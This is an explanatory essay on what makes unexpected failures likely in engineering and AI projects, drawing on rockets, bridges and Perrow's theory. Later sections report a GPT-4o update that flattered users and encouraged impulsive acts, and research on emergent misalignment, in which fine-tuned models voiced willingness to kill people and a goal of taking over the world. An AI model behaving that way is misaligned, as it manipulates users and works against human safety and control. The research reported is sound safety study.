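# Conditions That Make Unexpected Failures Likely in Engineering and AI Projects

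## What an unexpected failure is, and what can be known about it in advance

Before an engineering project runs, the people responsible for it usually list the ways it could go wrong. An unexpected failure is one whose mechanism was missing from that list or was given far too low a probability. Safety engineers and project management researchers claim that certain features of a project make such failures more likely: novelty, complexity, late feedback, earlier surprises, unearned confidence, and time pressure. Such a feature is a condition of unexpected failure, or a condition for short, if an outsider can see it before the project runs.

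The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence started, at a height of about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded, according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry. The fault was in a piece of guidance software that came from the older Ariane 4 and served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. According to BTW Media's account of the inquiry's findings, the software converted a 64-bit value into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 5's flight the value exceeded that limit, the conversion failed, and the unit that measured the rocket's position and attitude shut down. The rocket had two such units, which were identical and failed about one data cycle apart.

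On 3 June, the day before the launch, a person with access to the programme's papers could have checked three facts about Ariane 5's guidance system: the new rocket would fly on software from an old one, the software's specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and the tests of the whole control loop had used simulated readings in place of the real units. That person probably could not have predicted that a particular number would overflow. But hindsight picks these three facts out of a very large programme, and an assessor might have found equally worrying facts about parts that went on to work.

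### Known, underappreciated and unknown risks

A known risk is a way of failing that the project has listed and estimated roughly correctly. An underappreciated risk is one that someone had noticed but whose probability or harm the project greatly underestimated. An unknown risk is one that nobody on the project had thought of, often called an "unknown unknown" or "unk-unk" in the literature. Unexpected failures come from unknown and underappreciated risks. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2016) treats the two together because a safety calculation misses both.

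They classify both space shuttle losses as underappreciated. Challenger was lost in 1986 after hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in a booster, and Columbia in 2003 after insulating foam from the fuel tank punctured the wing. Before the accidents, engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. Risk analyses had not covered what happened in the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full risk assessment of a nuclear plant, did not include the possibility that poor control-room instruments might keep a reactor from getting its emergency cooling water, and no risk analysis of the time covered mistakes like those the operators made at Chernobyl.

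Fukushima is harder to classify. Benjamin and colleagues call it a known risk, but acknowledge in a footnote that others would call it an underappreciated one. With only one such accident on record, nobody can tell whether it was a rare event whose probability had been estimated well or a common one whose probability had been estimated badly. Japan's parliamentary inquiry nevertheless concluded that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented" (quoted in Judge, Elahi and colleagues, *Beyond the limits of knowledge*).

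### Why an unlisted scenario counts as zero

Probabilistic risk assessment is the standard way to quantify the danger. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences. An analyst lists the scenarios, estimates the probability of each, and adds up the probabilities of those that end in loss. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes quantitative risk analysis in much the same terms.

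Take an invented rocket with three scenarios on its list. The engine fails on 1 flight in 100, the stages fail to separate on 1 in 200, and a guidance unit breaks on 1 in 500. The chance of losing a flight is then

0.010 + 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.017, or about 1 in 59.

(Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the total, because two faults could occur on the same flight.) Now suppose that the guidance software also contains a flaw that will destroy 1 flight in 20, and that nobody has thought of it. The real chance of loss is 0.067, about 1 in 15, while the official figure remains 1 in 59. Leaving the flaw off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, which no engineer on the project would have agreed to do. More data on the engine would not correct the error. If somebody had noticed the flaw but estimated its probability at 1 in 1,000, the total would have been about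 1 in 56, still far below the real chance of loss.

Garrick himself later named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the method handles component failures well when they spread along the connections the designers built in, but it handles interactions that have little to do with those connections badly. For example, the foam on the shuttle's fuel tank was there to insulate the tank, so a diagram of what the shuttle's parts do for one another would not connect the foam to the front edge of the wing.

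### Whether one can predict the unforeseen

An analyst can always add an "everything else" line to the list, but it is hard to decide what probability to give it. A reader may object that estimating this probability is a contradiction, because a failure we could predict would not be unforeseen.

Nobody can identify a particular unexpected failure in advance, but it is possible to estimate how many failures a list of risks has missed. The same method can be used to estimate the number of errors in a book. Suppose two proofreaders read the book separately and each finds 20 errors, 10 of which are the same. The second reader caught half of the errors the first reader found. If the second reader catches half of all errors, the book has about 40. Together the readers found 30, so about 10 remain, though nobody knows what they are. This estimate assumes that the readers have different blind spots.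 If some errors are hard for everybody to see, more than 10 remain. Similarly, if two engineering teams with the same training each listed risks, they would have missed more than this method estimates.

Past projects offer another route. Benjamin and colleagues tabulated the launches of nineteen rocket systems between 1957 and 1999. Among flights that were one of a system's first five, 28 per cent failed to reach orbit, against about 7 per cent of all flights. Most of those early flights took place before Ariane 5's, so a sceptic in June 1996 had good grounds for distrusting any very small official figure, whatever was on the list. (Builders knew about some of the risks behind those early losses, so the difference is not a clean measure of the unexpected.)

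It is also possible to tell roughly where the missing risks are. In *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), the operations management researchers Tyson Browning and Ranga Ramasesh argue that although we don't realise which specific things we are missing, we can look at a project and see that it probably has such unknowns, and why. One of their cases is the opening of Terminal 5 at London's Heathrow airport in March 2008. The British Airways team had concentrated on equipping the building and testing its services, and had neglected staff training and day-to-day logistics. On the first day, many staff could not find parking and then could not log in to the computers. The airline cancelled hundreds of flights, thousands of bags went missing, and the disruption cost $32 million. The team could have seen that too little had been done to prepare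 staff without foreseeing the parking problem. In 2008, Loch, Solt and Bailey described a procedure for checking each part of a new venture for such gaps, and Browning and Ramasesh supply a grid of places to search.

They say their claim covers only what they call knowable unknowns, things the project could have found out but didn't. Some failures would escape any search a project could practically carry out, and for those it can only estimate the total.

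### What somebody already knew

Browning, in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, thinks that most of what surprises a project may be knowable in advance. He writes that investigations of shuttle accidents, train derailments and cost overruns commonly find that someone on the project had a key piece of knowledge that never reached the top decision-makers. This is usually called an "unknown known", one of the four boxes in a table of knowns and unknowns that Smithson, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, traces to a 1993 paper by the philosopher Ann Kerwin.

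NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter is a clear example of an unexpected failure. NASA lost the spacecraft in September 1999 because one organisation had written software in metric units while another entered data in imperial units. Each group knew its own units, but according to Aerospace America, everyone assumed that all the teams were using the same ones.

A more recent example is the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in April 2025 and soon withdrew. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. By OpenAI's own account, the automated tests had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of this kind of flattery, called sycophancy, for some time, but no test before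 release tracked it. The risk was therefore known but underappreciated. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these systems closely, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting the test results overrule the testers' impressions.

Stories like these may be more persuasive than they should be. After a disaster, investigators look for someone who had doubts, and on any large project they will probably find one, but nobody looks for doubters on projects that turned out fine. Judge and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight distorts, and they rely on the breadth of their cases to limit the damage, but all of those cases are failures. The cases do establish that knowledge can be present in a project without reaching the people who decide. We can't tell from them how often a voiced doubt turns out to be right.

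### The six factors of Ramasesh and Browning

*A conceptual framework for tackling knowable unknown unknowns in project management* (Ramasesh and Browning, 2014) is the fullest attempt to identify which projects are prone to unknowns. It names six factors. Ramasesh and Browning restated the framework for managers a year later, and most of the examples in the table are theirs.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
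|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Many different parts, with many links between them | The US insurance site HealthCare.gov had to work with systems across many government departments, and its launch in October 2013 ran into integration problems |
| Complicatedness | How hard the project is for its own people to understand | An automatic gearbox has more parts than a manual one, yet drivers find it simpler; the mechanic may not |
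| Dynamism | Parts and links that keep changing | A regulator issues new rules halfway through, and the goals, the product and the suppliers change with them |
| Equivocality | Information too vague to act on | Nobody can say who needs to be at a meeting, so everybody comes just in case |
| Mindlessness | Habits of mind that keep individuals from noticing warnings | A manager trusts the stock records and sends nobody to look at the shelves |
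| Project pathologies | Structures and cultures that keep problems out of sight | People with doubts keep quiet, and the manager takes their silence for support |

Ramasesh and Browning built this conceptual framework from existing theories, case analyses and experience, and they present the links between the factors and the unknowns as propositions. They did not test these statistically by scoring a sample of projects on the six factors and counting the surprises, so there are no weights for comparing the importance of, for example, dynamism and equivocality. The factors also overlap. By their own description, dynamism adds to complexity, and equivocality adds to both complexity and complicatedness, so adding up a project's ratings on each factor would count some things twice. Earlier writers on accidents drew up largely similar lists. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though the writers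 had mostly studied the same disasters.

Someone judging a project can divide the factors into those that create hidden failures and those that keep existing ones hidden. Complexity and dynamism create hidden failures because they multiply the ways things can go wrong. Mindlessness and project pathologies create few failures and mostly keep existing ones hidden. Complicatedness largely belongs with them, since it describes what people can't see, and equivocality does some of each. The number of flaws left at launch is the number created multiplied by the fraction that people miss. Suppose a complex project contains 40 serious flaws and its people find 36 of them before launch, while a simple project contains 10 and its people, who have learned not to bring bad news, find 4. The simple project launches with 6 flaws and the complex one with 4.

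Conditions that conceal problems do further harm because they make an assessor's evidence unreliable. Browning asks his students which of two very similar projects is riskier, the one with 100 risks on its list or the one with none. He reports that many executives wrongly choose the one with 100. Strict supervision can also hide problems. *Explaining Reverse Outcome Tight Control*, a case study of a construction project, describes people who did what the controls required and so did not respond to problems the controls did not cover. The managers saw the behaviour they expected and did not know that problems were developing.

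An assessor will therefore do best to begin with what the project's people can least easily disguise. The first thing to assess is how new the design, scale and setting are, which drawings and a history of earlier projects will mostly show. The next is how complex the system is and how fast trouble in one part would reach the others. After that comes how late feedback arrives, which the six factors cover only indirectly. On Ariane 5, for example, the real guidance units were first exposed to the rocket's trajectory in flight, when nobody could correct anything. Once work has begun, the assessor can also look at what surprises the project has had so far and what its people did about them. The last questions are how confident those people are, what they have done to earn that confidence, and how hard somebody is pressing them to finish, because their answers are the hardest to check.

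## Judging how new the design, the scale and the setting are

Engineers trust their tests, formulas and rules of thumb because these worked on earlier designs. But these methods rest on assumptions that happened to be true of those designs. When a new project breaks one of the assumptions, the methods still give an answer, and engineers are unlikely to check the assumption if it was never written down.

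Suppose a builder sizes beams by a rule that allows for traffic but ignores the beam's own weight. In a 10-metre beam, that weight uses up 4 per cent of the strength, so ignoring it does no harm. If the builder makes the beam longer and keeps its proportions, its weight grows with the cube of its length but its cross-section grows only with the square, so the stress from its own weight grows in proportion to its length. At 100 metres the weight uses up 40 per cent of the strength, and at 250 metres the beam breaks under its own weight, even though the rule worked in every test at 10 metres. The problem is old enough that Galileo began a book with stories of large ships and obelisks that broke after builders had scaled them up from smaller ones, as Henry Petroski, a civil engineer and historian at Duke University, recalls in an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC,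 2006).

### Four kinds of novelty

A project can use a new technology, stretch or trim a familiar design, use a familiar design in a new environment, or combine familiar parts in a new way. The table lists a question for identifying each kind of novelty. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, a 2023 paper by McCormick, Graydon and colleagues from NASA's Langley Research Center, describes the battery and galley sink cases.

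| What is new | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Who has run this in service, for how long, and where? | Soon after Boeing's 787 entered service, its new lithium-ion batteries caught fire twice, and the fleet stopped flying |
| The scale or proportions | Which dimension, weight or safety margin lies outside the range of what has worked before? | A bridge longer or lighter than its predecessors |
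| The environment | What will the system meet that earlier versions never met? | Ariane 5 flew Ariane 4's software on a different trajectory |
| The combination | Which of these parts have never worked side by side? | A galley sink overflowed and ruined all four of an airliner's generator control units, which sat close together below it |

People usually notice a new technology because somebody had to argue for it. The builders of the Titan submersible, which imploded in 2023, advertised its carbon-fibre hull. The other three kinds of novelty are easier to miss because every part has a good record, though from use at another size or in other surroundings. An assessor can ask the team to list the earlier examples it is relying on, marking the largest, the lightest and the most heavily loaded, and check whether the new design falls within that range. A team's claim that nothing is new means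 little if it can't produce such a list.

### Four bridges

Much of the evidence on scale comes from bridges. Paul Sibly wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of London on predicting structural failures, and in 1977 he and his adviser, Alastair Walker, published a study of 143 accidents. According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, they found that several famous collapses had the same history, in which an effect that hardly mattered in the early examples of a design grew with scale until it brought a bridge down. Petroski retells the collapses in American Scientist (2004).

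The Dee Bridge in Britain fell in 1847. Builders then seldom cast iron beams longer than about 30 feet, so for wider gaps they joined beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties. The Dee Bridge, at nearly 100 feet, was the longest of this type. The government's inspector disliked the type but virtually admitted that he had approved the bridge because so many others seemed to work. The ties, which engineers considered a reserve of strength, squeezed and bent the beams, which buckled by twisting sideways.

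At the Tay Bridge in Scotland, the neglected effect was wind. On a December night in 1879, the bridge's highest girders fell into the river with a train and 75 passengers. Its engineer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what the bridge may have met that night.

The Quebec Bridge was designed to have the longest cantilever span in the world, at 1,800 feet. It collapsed during construction in 1907 with 86 workers on it, and 11 survived. The parts that buckled were its compression members, which carry load by being squeezed. Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* quotes the complaint that engineers had applied the rules for ordinary columns to enormous steel pillars without any experiments to back them.

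The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Suspension bridges had become steadily more slender, and designers no longer considered how a moving deck and the wind act on each other. An assessor who looked only at span would have missed how unusual the bridge was. It was only the third longest suspension bridge, but its length was 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of New York's George Washington Bridge. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, which still stands even though it nearly doubled the record span when it opened in 1931.

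Scale explains some of the four failures better than others. None of the Tay Bridge's individual spans was larger than those engineers had built before, and the president of the court of inquiry called the bridge badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained. At Quebec, the chief consulting engineer never visited the site. The Tacoma failure was also less surprising than it looks. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, understood in the 1850s that a deck must be stiff to resist wind, and several suspension bridges had swayed alarmingly shortly before 1940. Engineers had once known about this risk and later underestimated it.

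Petroski's chapter *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) reports that in the years before such collapses, Sibly found longer spans, more slender structures, growing confidence in analysis, or smaller safety factors, and usually several together. All four are visible before a collapse. They must also have been present in many cases where no bridge fell, but Sibly started from collapses, so we can't tell from his cases how many.

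### The thirty-year cycle

The bridge collapses of 1847, 1879, 1907 and 1940 came 32, 28 and 33 years apart. In 1970, thirty years after the Tacoma collapse, two steel box girder bridges fell during construction, the Milford Haven Bridge in Wales and the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne. Small imperfections and stresses left by welding had made their plates buckle. Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, and for knowledge of a design method's limits to be lost as a result.

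The pattern consists of four intervals between five dates that the investigators chose. If their 143 accidents had been spread evenly between 1847 and 1970, there would have been more than one a year to choose from. The investigators had to judge whether a design was well established and whether its behaviour was new, and another historian might judge some cases differently. Sibly and Walker offered the interval only as "a point for discussion".

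In 1993 Petroski named cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from straight cables that run directly to the towers, as the type most likely to fail next. Their spans had grown far beyond what their inventors intended, and their cables were vibrating in wind and rain. The University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported that he predicted a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically in or around 2000.

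No such bridge had failed by 2004, and Petroski then proposed that two footbridges fulfilled the forecast. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000. Both had swayed sideways under crowds, but neither collapsed and neither was the type he had named. When an interstate highway bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range". Brady reports that Petroski later excluded that bridge because undersized steel plates had caused the collapse, while Utne Reader's *“Good Enough” Bridges Aren’t Good Enough* counts it, like Tacoma, as part of the cycle. A forecast that fits so many different outcomes has little predictive value, and the next date, about 2030, deserves no special weight.

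The footbridges are better evidence for the mechanism. People walking push slightly sideways as well as down, and the sideways push has half the frequency of their footsteps. Designers had ignored it because it had never caused trouble in footbridges. These two bridges naturally swayed at about the frequency of that push, and once the bridges began to move, people fell into step with the swaying to keep their balance, which made it worse. Before the Solferino opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat to reveal such weaknesses, but it still swayed on opening day. Crowds had also set road bridges swaying in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987, but footbridge engineers generally treated these cases as oddities.

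### Reasonable beliefs that turn out to be false

The sociologist John Downer thinks that no engineer, however skilled, could have foreseen some accidents. His main example, in a 2011 paper, is a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight on which a large section of a Boeing 737's roof tore off in the air. Graydon (2023), in *Safety expertise matters more than you might think*, lists the same flight among the accidents that revealed something previously unknown, in this case that many short flights in humid, salty air speed up metal fatigue.

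Downer argues that engineers can learn about real flight from a test only if the test resembles real flight in every respect that matters. They have to judge which respects matter, and they can't check every such judgement, because each check depends on further judgements. Some well-supported beliefs will therefore be false, and an accident may be the first sign that one is. He calls such accidents epistemic accidents and expects more of them where designs are more innovative. It is hard to say how many accidents are of this kind. Even Downer's main example, the Aloha flight, has a more ordinary explanation, since the official investigation blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage.

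In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer asks how jetliners can be so reliable if tests are so fallible. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A hundred test aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to log that many hours. He answers that manufacturers have kept to much the same design for decades, flown it for an enormous number of hours and corrected it after each accident. On this view, the builder of a radically new machine can't claim the same reliability by following the same procedures. A critic could reply that manufacturers have since introduced electronic flight controls and composite airframes without a wave of crashes, so careful analysis must also contribute to reliability.

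McCormick and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from inside the industry. Most methods of hazard analysis ask "what if" about each piece of a design, but an analyst can't answer with an outcome they can't conceive of. Engineers learned that hail affects jet engines differently from rain only after an airliner lost thrust in both engines, and few appreciated the danger of volcanic ash until another lost thrust in all its engines in 1982. Experience can even mislead, since adding material often makes a bridge safer but software is often made safer by removing code. The paper recommends trying new technology first where failure does little harm, for example in a pilotless crop-spraying aircraft over an empty field. Some writers on AI doubt that the most capable systems will allow such a harmless first try. The paper's evidence is a collection of cases, and it doesn't compare failure rates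 between new and old designs.

### Old designs fail too

Most bridges are old, so old bridges can account for most failures even if a new bridge is more likely to fail. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes a set of 503 bridge failures in which the average age was 52.5 years and only eight bridges fell during construction. These figures do not show how risky a new bridge is. If 10,000 old bridges each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and 200 new ones each have a 1 in 100 chance, about ten old bridges and two new ones will fail each year, although each new bridge is ten times as likely to fail.

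A new design can also remove known faults. Roebling studied the suspension bridges that had failed and learned from them how to keep a deck still in the wind, using weight, stiffening trusses and steadying cables (NASA, 2006). After the Tay disaster, engineers gave up Bouch's plan for a suspension bridge over the Firth of Forth and successfully built a massive cantilever bridge, then a fairly unfamiliar type. Petroski thinks that untried designs often do well after a disaster because their designers start from fundamentals and take little for granted.

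If he is right, the most dangerous project may be the tenth in a successful series, which its team considers routine. But care does not make a new design safe. Rocket builders knew that early flights were risky, yet these flights failed unusually often in the launch records of Benjamin and colleagues. The Atlas and Delta rockets became dependable only with repeated launches. An assessor should therefore worry about any large novelty, especially when the team denies that there is any.

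### Emergent misalignment

AI developers often fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that, in answers to unrelated questions, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a goal of taking over the world. Nothing like this was in the training examples, and a model fine-tuned on secure code did not do it. The result was unexpected because it was natural to assume that fine-tuning on a narrow task would mostly change how the model did that task. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

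The model misbehaved 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the team had selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, though even 6 per cent would be far too high for a product.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the team discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Before publishing, they measured how unexpected it was by giving other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asking how surprising each would be. According to the team's announcement, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is better evidence than most stories of surprise because the researchers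 answered before hindsight could affect their judgment. But their task was easier than anticipating failures in a project, since they only had to judge results that somebody else had already thought of.

Later work found the effect in many other settings. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a study in which fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports produced it at higher rates than insecure code did. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on these three subjects gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 per cent of prompts on other subjects. Harmful examples may not be necessary. *Position* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned models on odd but harmless preferences, aesthetic in one case and scatological in the other. Of the coherent answers, 5.9 and 4.5 per cent respectively were judged misaligned, compared with about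 4 per cent in an earlier study that used malicious code.

Other results suggest the effect is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to apparently minor properties of the training data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but much of the improvement came from a difference in response length and disappeared when the experimenters evened the lengths out. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning wears away the good behaviour learned in earlier training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the evidence for each explanation comes from a different mix of models and data, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another. Without an agreed explanation, a developer can't predict from theory which new training sets will be safe.

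### When the design changes faster than the record

Downer's explanation of why jetliners are safe depends on their design staying much the same while experience builds up. AI developers often replace a model within a year. This rapid change is itself a kind of novelty, because much of the experience is with systems no longer in use.

A widely used chatbot gives its developer plenty of experience, but that experience may not apply to the next model. If a chatbot holds a million conversations a day, a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations will appear about ten times a day, and its developer can find it within a week. Experience with emergent misalignment, however, applied only partly to later models. Evans (2025), one of Betley's co-authors, reported in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1. Changing a model's earliest training didn't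 prevent the effect. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after the kind of fine-tuning that causes it, including those that had behaved best before.

Size seems to matter for AI models, as it did for the bridges. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve openly available models on insecure code, each in two runs with different random seeds. Only two models showed the effect in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Three others showed it in one run. A laboratory that had tried only the smaller models might have dismissed the effect as a fluke. Twelve models is a small sample, though, and they mention another team that often saw the effect in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on medical data.

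They also found that stopping the training earlier would have avoided the effect in five of the seven runs that showed it, while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about its task. They conclude that the effect is an avoidable by-product of too much training. But a developer would have to ask the model about things other than code to know when to stop, and few developers had a reason to do that before 2025.

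Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested directly whether lessons from weaker models help to predict stronger ones. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 sets of data and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour increased. A forecaster then had to predict the results for the five most capable models, on data it had not met before. Their measure was roughly how often a forecaster gives a higher risk to a case that went wrong than to one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models, asked directly, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A system built for the purpose, which had learned from the twelve weaker models, scored 0.80. It relied mainly on reading the training data, and it did better than AI models that could see how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data. (Those models had no training in forecasting, so the comparison does not isolate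 the value of the weaker models' results.)

Some experience evidently carries over. But Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and the answers may not match what a model does in open conversation. They also used small training sets of 1,000 examples. Their forecaster looks only for the kind of misbehaviour that a user specifies, so it could not have warned a developer about emergent misalignment before somebody discovered the phenomenon.

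For a new model, an assessor can ask what it can do that the last one could not, and whether the last one was harmless because it behaved well or because it lacked the ability to do harm. Suppose a company's previous assistant never deleted a customer's files in a year of use. That year is some evidence about its successor if the assistant had permission to delete the files, but not if the assistant had no access to them and its successor does.

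## Judging how complex the system is and how fast trouble spreads through it

A project built entirely from familiar parts can still fail unexpectedly because of how those parts affect one another. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling, determine how prone it is to accidents that nobody can foresee.

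### Perrow's two properties

Interactive complexity is how much parts can affect one another in ways that the designers and operators did not foresee. An assembly line has little of it. When one station stops, the next has nothing to do, and everyone can see why. *When accidents are normal* quotes Perrow's description of complex interactions as those "outside the normal production sequence". The galley sink that ruined an airliner's generator control units is an example, since no diagram of the electrical system would include a sink.

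A system is tightly coupled when it lacks the slack, time or barriers that would stop a fault in one part from spreading to others. A bakery that tips flour straight from the lorry into the mixer cannot bake when a delivery is late, while one that keeps a week's flour in its storeroom can carry on.

A system can have either property without the other, so Perrow charted industries with one property on each axis. Three of these examples come from that chart, which Marais (2005) reproduces in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*. The university example comes from *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*.

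| | Mostly simple interactions | Many complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines | Universities |

A nuclear plant is more complex than a dam and has less slack than a university. A dam can fail suddenly, but it has few parts and engineers know most of the ways it can fail. The people and departments of a university affect one another in ways nobody could chart, but if a professor leaves, the university can hire another while the rest of its work goes on.

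Perrow thought that systems like nuclear plants would have accidents however good their operators were. Small failures happen all the time in any large system. In a complex one, two or three of them can combine in a way that nobody planned for, giving the operators readings that make no sense to them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives the example of Three Mile Island, where two contradictory pressure gauges added to the confusion. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads while the operators are still working out what is happening. Perrow called the result a system accident, or a normal accident, by which he meant that it follows from how the system is built, not that it happens often.

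Perrow thought that reorganising the staff would not solve the problem. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains why. Tightly coupled systems need central authority, because a small mishap can quickly become a disaster. Complex systems need decisions to be made by people on the spot, who understand how the equipment works. Perrow thought that an organisation could not fully provide both.

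He also distrusted extra safety devices, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

The word "inevitable" does not specify how often accidents happen. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a system accident each year, it would certainly have one if it ran for ever, but the chance over a 40-year working life is only about 0.4 per cent. For a country running 400 such plants for 40 years, the chance of at least one accident is about 80 per cent. Perrow's conclusion therefore matters more to a government choosing a technology than to someone judging a single project, who needs to know how much complexity and coupling raise the risk.

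### Counting the possible interactions

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. In a system of n parts, each part could affect n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2.

A system of 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts, a system of 100 has 4,950, and a system of 1,200 has 719,400. If an engineer needed an hour to check each pair, checking them all would take about a week for 10 parts, nearly three years for 100, and about 400 years for 1,200. Accidents can also need three things to go wrong together, and 100 parts make 161,700 groups of three.

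Most pairs of parts don't matter, because two parts can interact only if something connects them, such as a wire, a pipe, heat, a shared supply or a person who handles both. A seat cushion and a radio on the same aircraft will probably never affect each other. Designers can limit connections to reduce the number of pairs they have to check. If they divide 100 parts into ten groups of ten and let the groups affect one another only as wholes, there are 45 pairs inside each group and 45 pairs of groups, for a total of 495 instead of 4,950.

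Now suppose all 100 parts share a power supply. This adds only 100 lines to the drawing, but a part that disturbs the supply can now disturb any of the other 99, so all 4,950 pairs can interact again. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the number of interacting pairs, and an assessor learns more by asking what connects the parts than by counting them.

### Signs of complexity and coupling

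Shared components are the easiest sign of complexity to find. An assessor can list everything that many parts depend on, such as a power supply, a cooling loop, a software library or a password, and ask what would stop working if each one failed or behaved strangely. Backups belong on this list if they share a design, as Ariane 5's two guidance units did.

Some parts are connected only by being close together, like the galley sink and the generator control units, or the shuttle's foam and its wing. To find such pairs, the assessor needs a drawing that shows where everything is, and should ask what would happen if each item leaked, burned or fell off.

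Feedback is harder to see. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began using controllers that adjusted their own settings as they ran. Some worked well for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled down again. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that during steady running the controller received too little varied information to keep its settings accurate, so they drifted until the system became unstable. The oscillation then supplied the missing information, and the controller corrected itself. Williams and Yampolskiy say the designers could not have predicted this because it happened only when the controller was running the real plant. An assessor should look for anything that adjusts itself based on results it has affected.

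One can judge coupling by comparing how long a fault takes to do serious harm with how long people take to notice it, understand it and act. If a fault can do serious harm in two minutes and the staff need ten to respond, their skill will not help much.

The last sign is that nobody understands the whole system. The space shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups. Marais reports that at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with problems engineers had not completely resolved. A simple check is to ask several engineers separately what would happen if a particular part failed. If their answers differ, the team has found a gap in its knowledge.

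These questions apply to a particular design, whereas Perrow's chart rates whole industries. Marais points out that designers of pebble bed reactors intended them to be less complex and less tightly coupled than ordinary boiling water reactors, though both would be in the same place on the chart.

### A test on oil refineries

Few researchers have tested the theory with numbers. Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that there had been very few tests since Perrow's book appeared. Refineries suit such tests because they are numerous, do similar work, and must report accidental releases of hazardous substances.

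Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 refineries in the United States from 1993 to 1997. He compared the resources available to each refinery with its record of accidental releases and found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01). If there were no real relationship, one at least this strong would appear by chance in about 1 in 100 such studies. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A refinery short of money might, for instance, keep less storage between its units, so that a stoppage in one reaches the next sooner.

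This supports part of Perrow's theory, but only indirectly. Resources also pay for maintenance and training, which could affect releases without changing coupling. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a study of the same sample, reports the relationship in an analysis that controls for both complexity and coupling, which suggests that resources also matter in other ways. Many releases are presumably ordinary leaks, but Perrow was writing about several failures combining. A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect.

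Still, the result gives an assessor a reason to check the budget as closely as the design. Cuts to spare parts, storage or night staff can make a system more tightly coupled even if its design doesn't change.

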